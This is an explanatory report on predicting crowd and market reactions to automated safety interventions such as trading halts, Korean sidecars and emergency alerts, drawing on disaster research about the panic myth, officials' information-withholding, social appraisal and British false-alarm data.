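# Predicting how frightened crowds will respond to AI-driven alerts, warnings and trading halts

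## What counts as panic, and how an intervention changes behaviour

When people see an automated safety measure, such as a trading halt, a content warning or an emergency alert, they can draw conclusions from it and react in ways that cancel or reverse its benefit. This happened on China's stock exchanges in the first week of January 2016, just after they introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that stops all trading on a market for a set time after prices fall by a set amount. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On the Monday, the index fell 5% and trading stopped. When trading resumed, traders who expected the market to close for the day hurried to sell first. The index reached the 7% limit seven minutes after reopening, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016).

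On the Thursday the same thing happened within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the rule. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes Deng Ge, a spokesman for the securities regulator, as saying that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect." Deng also denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump, and economists still dispute how far an approaching halt speeds up the fall that triggers it (the "magnet effect"). A percentage threshold in the rulebook triggered every halt, without any AI involvement.

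Here, an intervention is an action that is meant to reduce harm and that the affected people can see or anticipate. The deployer is the organisation that puts an automated intervention into use and answers for its effects. In the Chinese case, the exchanges and the regulator shared that role. A deployer may wrongly assume that a frightened crowd will turn irrational and selfish, a belief that most disaster researchers reject as the panic myth. Or it may make the opposite mistake of assuming that people will carry on as if the intervention were not there.

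### Fear, flight and runs

People use "panic" to mean an emotion, a behaviour, or a rush in which those who act early do better. These have different causes, and a forecast that fits one can be badly wrong for another.

In its oldest sense, "panic" is an emotion. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, traced the word to the Greek god Pan, who could supposedly fill people with terror when nothing threatened them. Panic in this sense is extreme and groundless fear, and what the frightened person does next is secondary. Other writers use the word to mean flight, particularly when people drop even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon young children to save themselves. The sociologist Neil Smelser combined the two senses in 1963, defining panic as "collective flight based on a hysterical belief", which allowed him to discuss fleeing crowds alongside selling investors.

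Treating fear and flight together is a problem because people can be terrified without fleeing. Quarantelli reports that flight seems to depend on hope. People who believe themselves wholly trapped, in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine, do not flee, because they see no way out. A deployer who wants to predict flight therefore has to know what exits people can see and whether they expect those exits to stay open, and cannot learn this by measuring how frightened they are. Adrian, Amos and colleagues (2025), in *Glossary for Research on Human Crowd Dynamics*, also note that people may take several minutes or longer to start moving after they perceive an evacuation alarm.

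The same glossary, to which 65 crowd researchers contributed, splits "panic" into a feeling (sudden fear, a racing pulse), a disproportionate belief about the threat, and behaviours ranging from flight to selfish competition. It advises modellers who mean flight to write "flight", and those who mean pushing and trampling to name those acts. One reason is that an observer who calls a belief disproportionate usually knows more than the people in the building did, and has to guess at motives that cameras don't record.

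The modelling paper *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and panic escape* does not follow this advice. It defines panic as a surge of fear that overwhelms clear thinking, ties mass panic to herd behaviour, and attributes the Halloween crush in South Korea to panicked individuals. Adrian and colleagues hold that such crushes often happen because organisers let a space become overcrowded, and that talk of mass panic shifts the blame to the victims. Modellers' use of the term can be traced to an influential simulation paper from 2000. According to *Revisiting the paper Simulating dynamical features of escape panic* (2023), that paper used "panic" 37 times, whereas earlier studies of crowds and evacuations hardly mentioned "panic" or "herding". The 2000 paper listed clogging in an arch around an exit among the marks of panic, yet experimenters see some arching when they just instruct people to walk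 through a narrow gap. When a simulated crowd jams at a door, the cause may therefore be the door rather than fear.

A run is a rush to withdraw, sell or buy in which each person gains by acting before the others. People can join a run without being terrified or breaking any norms. The Chinese breaker, for example, closed the market at a 7% fall, which set a deadline for selling. A trader who calmly worked this out had a reason to sell at 6%, and reassurance would not have removed that reason. To predict a run, a deployer has to examine who gains by going first, how much, and by what deadline.

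Researchers as well as journalists have blurred this line. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013), a review of crowd modelling, reports a customary classification that groups stampedes with bank and stock-market panics as "escape panic", but calls the scheme sometimes questionable. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, counts five uses of the word, from the psychiatric panic attack to the moral panic, in which part of a population demands protection from a group it sees as dangerous. None of the five is a bank run, which Aguirre mentions only as a case of mass hysteria that leads to flight. That description leaves out the depositor's sound reason for withdrawing before others.

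An empty shelf does not prove that any of the three has occurred, either. For *Is it really "panic buying"?* (2022), Ntontis, Vestergren and colleagues interviewed 23 people in Britain about shopping at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The interviewees used "panic" to mean missing products, sensible preparation or worry, and seldom a loss of control. Earlier research cited in the paper found that only about 3% of shoppers bought excessive amounts of pasta. Many more added a little to each basket so they could shop less often, and supply chains with little spare stock could not keep up. Some interviewees did buy more because others were stockpiling, as happens in a run. The researchers recruited their small sample partly through personal contacts, so the study shows the range of motives but not how common each was.

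### The feedback loop

An intervention and the people it affects influence each other in a loop. Korea's sidecar, which suspends computer-executed program orders for five minutes after a sharp move in futures prices, is a convenient example because its trigger is simple and public. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) and *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) both set out its terms. For the main market, the KOSPI, the loop would run as follows.

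1. A system detects a signal. The exchange compares the price of futures on the KOSPI 200 share index with the previous day's close.
2. The intervention fires. If the price has moved by 5% or more and stays there for a minute, the exchange suspends program orders in the direction of the move.
3. People see the intervention or anticipate it. Traders know the rule and can watch the price approach the trigger.
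4. They infer something from it, perhaps that the fall is serious, perhaps only that their orders are about to get stuck.
5. They act on the inference, by selling at once or by preparing orders for the moment the suspension ends.
6. Others observe the action. Falling prices reach investors who had given no thought to the sidecar.
7. The measured danger changes. Futures keep trading throughout, so new sales can move the very price that the exchange is monitoring, and the circle begins again.

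The rulebook sets out the detection and the suspension, but the account of what traders infer and do is a hypothesis. Critics in Lee's article share it but do not test it. The feedback can also calm the market. If people take a halt as a sign that someone has the situation under control, they wait, prices steady and the signal fades.

Much therefore depends on the inference, and economists have worked out how it can go wrong. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) analyses a policymaker, such as a central bank with a currency peg, facing many small speculators. Each speculator either stays out and gets nothing, or attacks at a cost *r* between 0 and 1. An attacker gains 1 − *r* if the peg falls and loses *r* if it holds, so attacking pays when the chance of a fall exceeds *r*. The peg falls when the share of speculators who attack exceeds the bank's strength, *θ*.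 Only the bank knows *θ*; each speculator has an imperfect private estimate of it.

Suppose first that the cost of attack, *r*, is fixed and reveals nothing. At the tipping point, the share of speculators who attack equals the bank's strength, *θ*. A speculator who is undecided about attacking thinks the peg will fall with probability *r*, and under the model's assumptions that probability equals the share who stay out, 1 − *θ*. The tipping point is therefore *θ* = 1 − *r*, and the peg falls whenever *θ* is lower. In this case a stronger deterrent always helps. For example, raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 would save every bank with a strength between 0.4 and 0.7.

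The reasoning fails once the bank chooses *r* itself and pays for raising it. A very weak bank will not pay to defend a peg that is worth too little to it, and a very strong one has no need to. Speculators can therefore infer from a raised *r* that the bank is somewhere in between and worried enough to act. The model then has many possible outcomes. In one, speculators ignore a raised *r*, so no bank raises it. In the others, they attack less once *r* reaches a particular level, and banks of middling strength raise it to exactly that level. Which outcome occurs depends only on expectations. Angeletos and colleagues call this situation a policy trap.

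Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, shows that in one version of a regime change game, signalling through an intervention helps a policymaker in a strong position and harms one in a weak position when speculators' private information is relatively imprecise. These are theorems about stylised players. They establish that an intervention can backfire because of what it reveals, but do not estimate how often that happens.

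Visible security may make people feel safer, although many scholars have argued that it frightens them by hinting at danger. *Security interventions and perceived safety and threat following workplace terrorism* (2020) examined this among Norwegian ministry staff 10, 22 and 34 months after the 2011 bombing of Oslo's government district. Staff in ministries with more visible measures, such as roadblocks and guarded entrances, tended to feel safer at work, and the measures had no clear effect on whether they expected another attack. This evidence is modest because the association weakened when the researchers allowed for the passage of time, and its strength depended on which ministries the analysis included (p-values ran from 0.020 to 0.061). Several studies of schools, each of which collected data at only one point in time, found instead that students who saw more security felt less safe.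 Deployers cannot tell by intuition whether a measure will reassure or frighten people, so they have to ask the people concerned.

The last step of the loop, the change in the measured danger, can also make the measurement less reliable. *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Goldstein and Bond, 2012) considers a government that uses market prices to decide when to take corrective action. A speculator who knows that a firm is in trouble would normally profit by selling its shares, and the sale would lower the price to reflect the bad news. If the speculator expects the low price to prompt a rescue, there is less profit to be made and so less reason to trade. The price then carries less information just when the government relies on it. The later version of the work, under the same title (Bond and Goldstein, 2015), concludes that a government sometimes does best to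 commit itself to relying on prices less. Machine-learning researchers study a related problem, in which forecasts alter what they forecast, and call it performative prediction.

### Reactions before, during and after

People can anticipate an intervention and react before it happens if they know the rule or can guess it. While it is in force, they interpret it. After many interventions, people may come to distrust them if earlier ones were often wrong or useless, or may get used to them and stop noticing them.

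Lee reports critics' concerns that investors may rush to place orders before a Korean sidecar takes effect as prices near the trigger, and that unfilled orders may pile up during the five-minute pause and then flood the market. Critics also say the pause gives traders little information because, as Im points out, the trigger does not distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief imbalance caused by one large program trade. From January to 30 July 2026, the exchange imposed 72 sidecars on its two markets, and a capital-market official told Lee that frequent use had weakened the safeguard.

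By late September there had been 81 sidecars, 49 of them on the KOSPI, compared with 26 there in the crisis year of 2008. On 23 November the exchange imposed another, for the second session running, with the index down 5.11%, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). These counts are weak support for the critics, because a volatile market triggers many sidecars whether or not they work. On 28 and 29 July losses deepened after a sidecar until a full circuit breaker stopped trading, but Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics, told Lee that a correction was inevitable after such an overheated rise. To separate the effect of traders getting used to sidecars from that of market conditions, a researcher would have to compare reactions to early and late sidecars after falls of similar size.

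The timing also limits what a trial can measure. A test that shows people an alert once, without advance notice, can capture how they interpret it. It will miss anticipation, because participants did not know the rule beforehand, and habit, because the alert was not repeated.

### Which interventions use AI

Most of the evidence in the following sections comes from interventions without AI. In research on fires, bombings and crowd disasters, people responded to smoke, to one another, or to warnings from other people. Circuit breakers and sidecars follow fixed numerical rules, even where the orders they stop come from computers. In flash crashes, which are very fast price collapses with a quick recovery, the automated traders mostly ran on programmed instructions, and they were part of the crowd rather than the safeguard. Emergency alerts range from messages that an official sends by hand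 to warnings that software issues from sensor readings, and that software need not use AI. Content labels can come from human fact-checkers, a platform's rules or an AI classifier, and in many experiments the researchers wrote the labels themselves. AI is most directly involved in simulations with language-model agents, which are simulated people whose decisions a large language model produces.

Findings from older interventions carry over best where people respond to the intervention itself, regardless of what triggered it. A trader locked out of a market faces the same loss whether a fixed percentage limit or a neural network closed it, so the incentive to sell before a halt should remain. It is less certain how people would act in anticipation of an AI-driven halt. Everyone can see when prices are nearing a published 7% limit. An undisclosed or shifting trigger would be harder to predict,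 but people would also have more to guess about, and professional traders would study the system's past behaviour. Repetition may matter more, since an automated system can issue far more warnings than a human office would. People may also trust AI warnings more or less than human ones, and only tests with the actual label or alert can establish which.

AI could also be used at the detection stage. In 2025, Adrian and colleagues expected it to become able to detect crowd behaviour. A system that watches a square through cameras can register people running, but it takes a further inference to conclude that they are afraid or have any reason to be. A deployer who trains the system on footage labelled "panic" builds that inference into the alarm.

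## What disaster research found about panic

The idea that a running crowd is panicking goes back to nineteenth-century crowd theory. In *The Crowd* (1895), the French writer Gustave Le Bon argued that people in a crowd stop thinking for themselves, catch one another's feelings, accept any suggestion and fall into a shared, primitive state of mind. Le Bon never discussed flight from danger as such, as Aguirre points out, but later writers applied his theory to it. In 1924, the Chicago sociologists Robert Park and Ernest Burgess called panic "the crowd in dissolution" because people in a panic no longer share any purpose. Richard LaPierre wrote the first long sociological treatment of panic in 1938, using examples from newspapers and popular stories about disasters.

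Quarantelli started out close to this tradition. His 1954 model, according to Aguirre, described a person in panic as someone who disregards ordinary social ties and thinks only of getting away, though without wishing anyone harm. Fieldwork changed his mind. He helped found the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, whose researchers studied floods, earthquakes and tornadoes for five decades. In a letter that the sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) quotes in *Panic*, Quarantelli wrote that nearly 700 field studies had turned up only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic, and that he no longer thought social scientists should use the term. After the Second World War, the US Strategic Bombing Survey had similarly found terror and anguish in the bombed cities of Germany and Japan, but little chaos apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

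None of these studies involved AI, but they matter to a deployer because they show what frightened people do, and because officials' beliefs about panic affect what they are willing to tell the public.

### Two broadcasts

In October 1938 an American radio network broadcast a drama about an invasion from Mars, presented as news bulletins. Newspapers reported that listeners had fled in terror. In a 1940 study of the audience, the psychologist Hadley Cantril concluded that those who panicked lacked "critical ability". Quarantelli notes that, even on Cantril's own data, only 12% of the audience thought the broadcast might be real news. Cantril took his accounts of wild flight from newspapers, most of which had printed sensational anecdotes. He barely acknowledged this source, and the accounts read like survey findings.

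Researchers checked a similar report of panic more carefully in Sweden, where a radio station had broadcast a fictitious news programme about a nuclear plant accident that sent radioactive clouds over the south of the country. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic, and newspapers later wrote of people fleeing. Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues then surveyed the audience systematically and published the results in 1978. Fewer than 10% had believed the broadcast at all, fewer than 1% had done anything in response, and nobody had fled. Quarantelli concludes that the media created the panic almost entirely.

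These percentages describe the typical listener, but a deployer also has to think about the others. If an alert reaches ten million phones and 1% of recipients react, those 100,000 people could block roads or overload emergency lines even without mass panic. The broadcasts are also weak evidence of how people act in danger, because listeners who took the programme for fiction had nothing to flee from. Researchers had to study real emergencies to learn what people do when they know they are in danger.

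### A nightclub fire and a concert crush

The sociologist Norris Johnson studied two events in which a follower of Le Bon would have expected panic. The first was the fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in May 1977, which killed between 160 and 165 people, depending on the source. Clarke describes what happened in the club's Cabaret Room, which held about 1,200 people. Staff told the customers to leave, and most filed calmly towards two side exits. A few tried the front entrance, met smoke and fire, and turned back. Some people screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but only when smoke and flames entered the room. All the deaths occurred near the side exits, where people had been queuing.

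Even then, most people remained orderly, and helping was more common than aggression. Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have escaped if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner. On this reading, the building's layout, which was unsuited to an emergency, also contributed to the danger.

The second event was a crush outside the Riverfront Coliseum in Cincinnati before a Who concert in December 1979. About 8,000 people were waiting, far more than the site could hold safely. After the doors opened, about 25 people fell, and 11 died. Time's *Music: The Stampede to Tragedy* reported that a Cincinnati editor had called the young people in the audience "animals". Johnson (1987), in *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"*, analysed transcripts of interviews with concertgoers and with police officers who had been on duty. The interviews contradicted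 press accounts of people trampling others in a rush for the doors. People had tried to help one another, and most of those who did compete were trying to escape the crush rather than get into the concert. According to Clarke, some formed a human cordon around the fallen, but people further back did not know that anyone was down and kept pressing forward.

Johnson's *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, published the same year, offers a theory of "unregulated competition" to explain why crowds are sometimes unkind. On this account, people turn aggressive and selfish when they come to believe that civility is no longer required and that everyone may legitimately compete for advantage. They can do this without losing their reason. Johnson applied the theory to the fire, the concert and a 1985 run on a Cincinnati savings bank. If the theory is right, a deployer should worry less about how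 frightening a message is than about whether it implies that there is not enough safety, or cash, for everyone.

### Why people help, and what it costs them

Johnson argued that people behave in an orderly way because everyday roles and rules survive in an emergency. Waiters keep looking after customers, and people remain polite to the elderly. Jonathan Sime put more weight on attachment. In a study of the 1973 fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man, Sime found that ties to other people strongly influenced which exit someone chose, and that people tended to leave as a group. Mawson (2005) argued more generally, in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, that people under threat typically seek out familiar people and places, and that separation from loved ones distresses them more than physical danger does.

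Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) observe in *Everyone for themselves?* that both explanations depend on bonds that existed before the emergency, so they are less able to explain why strangers help each other. The social psychologist John Drury and his colleagues therefore proposed a model based on social identity, the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to a group. Passengers on a train may begin a journey with nothing in common. If a bomb goes off, they all face the same threat, and each can see that the others face it too. This sense of common fate changes how they think of themselves, from "me" to "us". They then care more about what happens to the others and expect help in return. The model predicts that people who feel this unity will help more, and will help strangers too.

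Drury's group examined the idea using accounts from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses of the London bombings of July 2005. Aguirre reports that these people described a feeling of unity, said it was partly why they helped one another, and took risks for strangers while they still thought they were in danger. This fits the model, but people gave the accounts afterwards. Someone helped by strangers may remember having felt close to them all along, so the help could have produced the feeling of unity rather than resulted from it.

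The researcher D. D. Smith happened to be at the Tower of London when a bomb exploded there in July 1974, and observed the reactions and interviewed survivors. Smith judged that 20 of the 80 people in the room acted in panic and another 20 in a confused way. Six of the 21 groups of families and friends showed panic, which sometimes spread between groups as they interacted. Other groups restrained their members, for example by telling them to stop dashing from the room. Smith's "panic" is an observer's judgment, and running out of a room after an explosion can be sensible. Still, a quarter of those present is a much larger share than in any of the broadcast studies, so forecasters should allow for some panic.

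Solidarity can also be deadly. In the Beverly Hills fire, members of larger groups were more likely to die (the correlation was 0.79). Aguirre and colleagues found a similar correlation (0.86) in the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, where thick, toxic smoke filled the building in under a minute and 100 of the 465 people inside died. People who had come alone took some of the shortest routes out and had the lowest death rate. Many women had been standing near the stage while the men from their groups were near the bar, and when the fire began they moved towards each other through the smoke. Larger groups probably had more deaths because people who searched for companions reached the exits after a jam had formed, but researchers have not agreed on an explanation. Members of larger groups also tended to stand further apart, which makes it hard to separate the effect of group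 size from that of distance.

A deployer cannot assume that cooperative people will do what is safest for them. Sime's and Aguirre's findings suggest that if an evacuation system directs two members of a family to different exits, they will look for each other before leaving, even though separate exits may be more efficient in theory. In the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, members of work groups who knew and cared for one another took the longest to start leaving.

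### Crushes and the exception of Bethnal Green

Some writers who otherwise rejected the idea of mass panic made an exception for the Bethnal Green disaster in London. On 3 March 1943, 173 people died there in a crush at an underground station used as an air-raid shelter. A siren sounded at 8:17 pm, and about 1,500 people had entered by 8:27, when British forces fired anti-aircraft rockets. According to the official inquiry, the crowd mistook the noise for German bombs, lost its self-control and surged. At about the same moment, a woman with a child fell near the foot of the stairs, which were uneven and badly lit and had no central handrail. The people behind her fell in turn until their bodies blocked the way.

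Barr, Drury and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 'stampedes'*, re-examined all 85 declassified transcripts from the inquiry. They concluded that only a small minority had misheard the rockets, so mishearing could not explain why most of the crowd pressed forward. German bombers were over London that night, although the nearest bomb fell two miles away. Recent changes in German tactics had also given people good reason to hurry. In the researchers' account, people went down into the shelter, as anyone would expect during a raid. The crowd was very dense, and those arriving did not know that the stairs were blocked.

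The evidence for this has weaknesses. The inquiry's 79 witnesses included wardens, engineers and police officers as well as survivors, and 52 of them were men, whereas 146 of the dead were women and children. The study set out to test criticisms of the mass-panic theory, and a single researcher coded the transcripts. The co-authors did discuss the coding, and a group representing survivors and families reviewed the draft. The witnesses also testified within two weeks of the disaster, when their memories were fresh.

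Other crushes show how density can kill without a stampede. Festival Insights describes a study of the 2010 Love Parade in Germany, where 21 people died. The study found that the crowd was so dense that pressure waves passed through it and lifted people off their feet. When 36 people died on the Shanghai waterfront on New Year's Eve in 2014, the press again reported a stampede, but a later investigation found that most had suffocated under compression. Death by compression rules out trampling but not panic, because a crowd can be compressed by frightened people or by calm people who cannot see what is happening ahead. An alarm that sends everyone to one entrance creates the same practical risk in either case, so the people at the back need to hear quickly that the way is blocked.

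### What officials believe, and what they withhold

If crowds mostly cope, it matters whether the people in charge know it. Drury, Novelli and Stott surveyed 448 people in Britain for *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (2013): 115 police officers, 120 football stewards, 46 civilian safety professionals such as emergency planners, 78 students and 89 other members of the public. Respondents rated statements about crowds and how to manage them from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). The table gives each group's average rating, where 4 is neutral.

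| Belief or recommendation | Police | Safety professionals | Stewards | Public | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds panic in emergencies | 4.07 | 3.86 | 5.77 | 5.30 | 5.42 |
| Crowds are subject to contagion | 5.30 | 5.32 | 5.64 | 5.85 | 5.78 |
| People in crowds act selfishly | 3.51 | 3.66 | 4.01 | 4.39 | 3.48 |
| Survivors help one another | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.67 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| Crowds need coercion | 3.95 | 4.02 | 5.63 | 4.89 | 4.26 |
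| Officials should restrict information | 2.76 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 3.38 |
| The emergency services alone should be in control | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.70 |

The better-trained groups were neutral about the claim that crowds panic, while stewards, students and the public believed it. But every group agreed that emotion and instinct overwhelm reason in an emergency crowd, and that the emergency services are less prone to panic than everyone else. Many people held contradictory views. For example, police officers agreed both that crowds exaggerate danger and that crowds underestimate it.

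Respondents who believed more strongly in mass panic were also more willing to restrict information, and the belief accounted for 19% of the variation in that willingness. Belief in civil disorder, the idea that social order breaks down in an emergency, accounted for 23% of the variation in support for coercion. The second figure is probably too high, because one of the statements about coercion mentioned the tendency of crowds to panic. Not every item in the survey is clearly a myth. For example, a person could reasonably agree with the contagion statement that false rumours spread easily through a crowd. The researchers recruited police officers partly through sympathetic colleagues, so the officers' average scores may not represent the profession. On average, every group rejected restricting information, so belief in panic does not automatically lead to secrecy.

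Officials' fear of public panic sometimes leads them to withhold information or use force, which Lee Clarke and Caron Chess called "elite panic" in 2008. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, representatives of the utility did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was. They were trying, in words that Clarke quotes, to "ease the level of panic and concern." Withholding information can also become routine. Drury and colleagues cite stewards and building managers who announce a fire in code, with a call for "Inspector Sands", to keep the public from knowing. They also cite the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which restricted information about preparing for chemical and biological attacks. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, exaggerated beliefs about looting served to justify a military response instead of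 a humanitarian one.

Such secrecy wastes time, and the nightclub fires show how little of it people may have. Sime's later review, *Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters*, covers five major fires, including those at Beverly Hills and Summerland, and the 1989 crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield. It links a pattern of late warnings in these disasters to misconceptions about panic. The link is hard to prove in any single case, because an organisation that has made a mistake has other reasons to keep quiet and can use fear of panic as a respectable excuse. Blaming panic afterwards can be just as convenient. Clarke notes that when about 130 people died at a football ground in Ghana in 2001, talk of a stampede drew attention away from the locked exits and from the police, who had fired tear gas into the crowd.

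Emergency workers still hold information back, and fear of panic is only part of the reason. In *Balancing Safety and Information*, Hinata, Rohde and Templeton (2026) interviewed three firefighters and three paramedics in Britain. The responders wanted to keep people calm and were wary of telling them too much. But they also thought that people who are told nothing will make something up, and they feared that bystanders would post details online that could distress victims' families. Six interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest that telling responders "crowds do not panic" would answer only some of their objections to openness. Drury and his colleague Stephen Reicher, writing in Scientific American, recommend that planners treat ordinary people as first responders and give them practical information about their situation.

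### How far the findings reach

The claim that panic is rare is based on many case studies. Clarke concedes that nobody has statistical evidence for it, because there has been no full survey of disasters, and Quarantelli's remark about 700 field studies was an expert's recollection in a letter. Still, the cases consistently support the claim across fires, bombings, air crashes and earthquakes. *Explaining a Collective False Alarm* (Barr, Drury and colleagues, 2024), a study of a crowd that fled along London's Oxford Street, suggests that even in false alarms people behave much as they do in real emergencies. This evidence is enough to reject panic as the default forecast, but not to estimate its probability.

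Much of the evidence also comes from survivors, who may prefer to remember themselves as calm and considerate, and researchers cannot interview the people who died. Survivors of the Station fire said they had not panicked but people around them had. Independently of these accounts, Rhode Island's chief medical officer at the time told Aguirre that the bodies showed no signs of blows, which makes widespread fighting at the exits unlikely.

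When survivors report panic, researchers often discount the word. After a plane crashed and burned at Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1999, one passenger said that "panic set in", then described letting a flight attendant and six to eight others out before him. Drury and Chris Cocking interviewed four people who had been caught in the Hillsborough crush. According to the University of Sussex's *Don't (use the term) 'panic', say psychologists* (2013), whenever these survivors talked of panic they also described order and cooperation, and they used the word partly to blame the police. Researchers can reasonably give more weight to what people say they did than to the label they put on it. But a researcher who accepts reports of calm and reinterprets reports of panic will find little panic, so the method works only where the descriptions are detailed.

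Most disaster researchers have stopped trying to judge whether people in an emergency act rationally and instead ask what people do and why, according to Social Science Space's *Looking at Emergencies and Disasters During COVID* (2020). This avoids judging frightened people with hindsight, but it also makes the rarity of irrational panic partly a matter of definition, since almost any flight makes sense to the person fleeing. The evidence on selfishness is more reliable because an observer can record who pushed, who queued and who went back for a friend.

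Quarantelli and Drury would both drop "panic" as a technical term, but Aguirre argued in November 2025 for keeping it and comparing its different meanings. He distinguishes five, including a diffuse, society-wide anxiety about uncontrollable risks. He guesses that panic attacks and mass hysteria, in which physical symptoms spread through a group without a medical cause, together account for 75 to 80% of research on panic, and flight for 5% or less, so someone who searches the literature for "panic" will mostly find work on subjects other than flight. Aguirre's own very broad definition covers spontaneous, coordinated behaviour by people who follow new norms under a perceived threat and with little time. Many of the orderly evacuations that critics cite against the panic myth would count as panic under this definition, which would make panic common.

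Engineers still use the older term "panic." In a 2021 search, Aguirre found 1,580 publications on computer simulations of building evacuation, and 401 of them mentioned panic. He estimated, however, that fewer than a fifth of engineering and computer-science studies still treat panic as irrational. A July 2025 review is titled *Issues of Crowd Evacuation in Panic Conditions*. A deployer who buys or adapts an evacuation model should therefore ask what its "panic" setting changes, such as walking speed, choice of exit or willingness to wait.

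None of this research supports a forecast about markets. Quarantelli explicitly left the economics literature on "financial panics" out of his review. In most of the disasters above, people could help a stranger and still escape, whereas depositors who let others withdraw first may lose their savings. Johnson's theory allows for that kind of competition, but the calm queues at the Beverly Hills Supper Club are not evidence that traders will be as orderly.

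## How alarm spreads from person to person

Crowds flee false alarms even though, unlike in a fire, there is no danger to see or smell. In their study of a false alarm on London's Oxford Street, Barr and colleagues note that in June 2017 a crowd in Turin ran after mistaking the sound of pepper spray for gunshots. Three people died and over a thousand were injured. Most people in such crowds never hear the original noise. They see others running, and a forecaster needs to know why that makes some of them run too.

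### Catching fear or inferring danger

One explanation for how alarm spreads is emotional contagion, the claim that an emotion passes between people through exposure alone. Le Bon held this view, and mathematical modellers still use the word "contagion", though they often mean only that a behaviour spreads. The rival explanation is social appraisal, set out by the psychologists Manstead and Fischer in 2001, in which people use others' visible emotions as evidence about what is happening and how to feel.

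Fear should spread whether people catch it through mere exposure or treat other people's fear as evidence of danger, so seeing the number of people fleeing grow doesn't show which account is right. If exposure is enough, people should catch fear from a stranger or a rival as readily as from a friend. If they are weighing evidence, they should be influenced more by those whose judgement they trust and whose situation they share, and they should look to others most when they cannot tell what is going on.

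The experimental evidence favours social appraisal. Barr and colleagues cite several studies in which emotions or behaviour spread more readily within a group than between members and outsiders, which contagion cannot explain. Other experiments, which tested fear and other emotions, found that people rely on social appraisal particularly when they are uncertain. A 2019 review by the psychologist Brian Parkinson concluded that emotional mimicry depends on how people already feel towards the other person and is not automatic.

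The University of Sussex's *Public behaviour in response to perceived hostile threats* describes two series of experiments on whether people flee when others do, set in a virtual-reality street modelled on Oxford Street. In the first, about 1,000 people watched an animated crowd either run from a noise or ignore it, then rated the threat and said whether they would run. In the second, with about 1,200 people, the researchers varied whether the fleeing crowd belonged to the participant's own group and whether there was a noise. They concluded that people are more influenced by others' flight when the situation is ambiguous and when those fleeing belong to their own group. The participants knew they were safe, so the experiments are better evidence of whom people follow than of how many would run in a real street.

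If people catch more fear from their own group because they pay more attention to it, as a defender of contagion could argue, then exposure alone is not enough to spread fear. People may still react automatically, for instance by flinching when a neighbour flinches, while also judging the danger from how others behave. A deployer who expects contagion would try to keep frightened people out of sight, whereas one who expects social appraisal would give everyone better evidence about the danger than the sight of strangers running.

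### Why a bang becomes a gunshot

Social appraisal does not explain why the first people run, since they are reacting only to a noise. When people misjudge danger, they usually underestimate it. They ignore fire alarms, and some people who saw debris during the attacks of 11 September 2001 at first mistook it for something harmless. Researchers often attribute this to a "normalcy bias", a tendency to believe that nothing unusual is happening, but that bias cannot explain why people flee from a dropped menu board.

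Someone who hears a bang may run when there is no attack (a false positive) or ignore a real one (a miss). Signal detection theory, which describes how people make decisions from unclear evidence, can account for both errors. How much evidence the person should require before running, called the criterion, depends on how likely an attack was beforehand and how bad each error would be.

Let *O* be the odds of an attack before the bang, and let *L* be how many times likelier such a bang is during an attack than on an ordinary day. Multiplying them gives the odds of an attack after the bang. Running makes sense when those odds exceed the cost of a needless run divided by the cost of a miss:

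*L* × *O* > cost of a needless run ÷ cost of a miss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of an attack are one in a million and that failing to run from one is 10,000 times as bad as running needlessly. The person should then run only if *L* exceeds 100. If recent attacks raise the odds to one in 100,000, the threshold falls to 10, and if they also make failing to run seem twice as bad, it falls to 5. This person would run from a bang that is 20 times as likely in an attack as otherwise (*L* = 20) after the recent attacks, but not before them. People may behave roughly as if they had done this calculation, although they don't actually do it.

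Some experimental evidence supports this. Wormwood and colleagues found in 2016 that reminding people of the Boston Marathon bombings made them readier to see a figure as holding a gun rather than a harmless object. A lower threshold for seeing danger helps people notice a real attack sooner, but it also makes them flee more often when there is no threat, so we should expect a campaign that raises vigilance to produce some false alarms.

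### False alarms in Britain, 2010 to 2019

If the theory is right, false alarms should follow real attacks. In *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022) identified 126 false alarms from 626 articles found in a news database. The researchers could confirm only 26 cases in which groups of people had run. The causes of these "urgent" incidents included an overheating laptop, fireworks and several fights.

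Fewer than half of the 26 incidents involved competitive behaviour such as pushing or trampling, though this does not show how many people in each crowd pushed. News articles mentioned pushing, trampling and screaming more often than video clips showed them, which suggests that the articles exaggerated. The crowd flights injured 19 people, 16 of them on Oxford Street in November 2017, while the events that triggered them, such as a car crash and a knife fight, injured 47. The deaths in Turin, where the crowd was in a relatively enclosed square, show that low injury figures from Britain may not hold where people have less room to escape.

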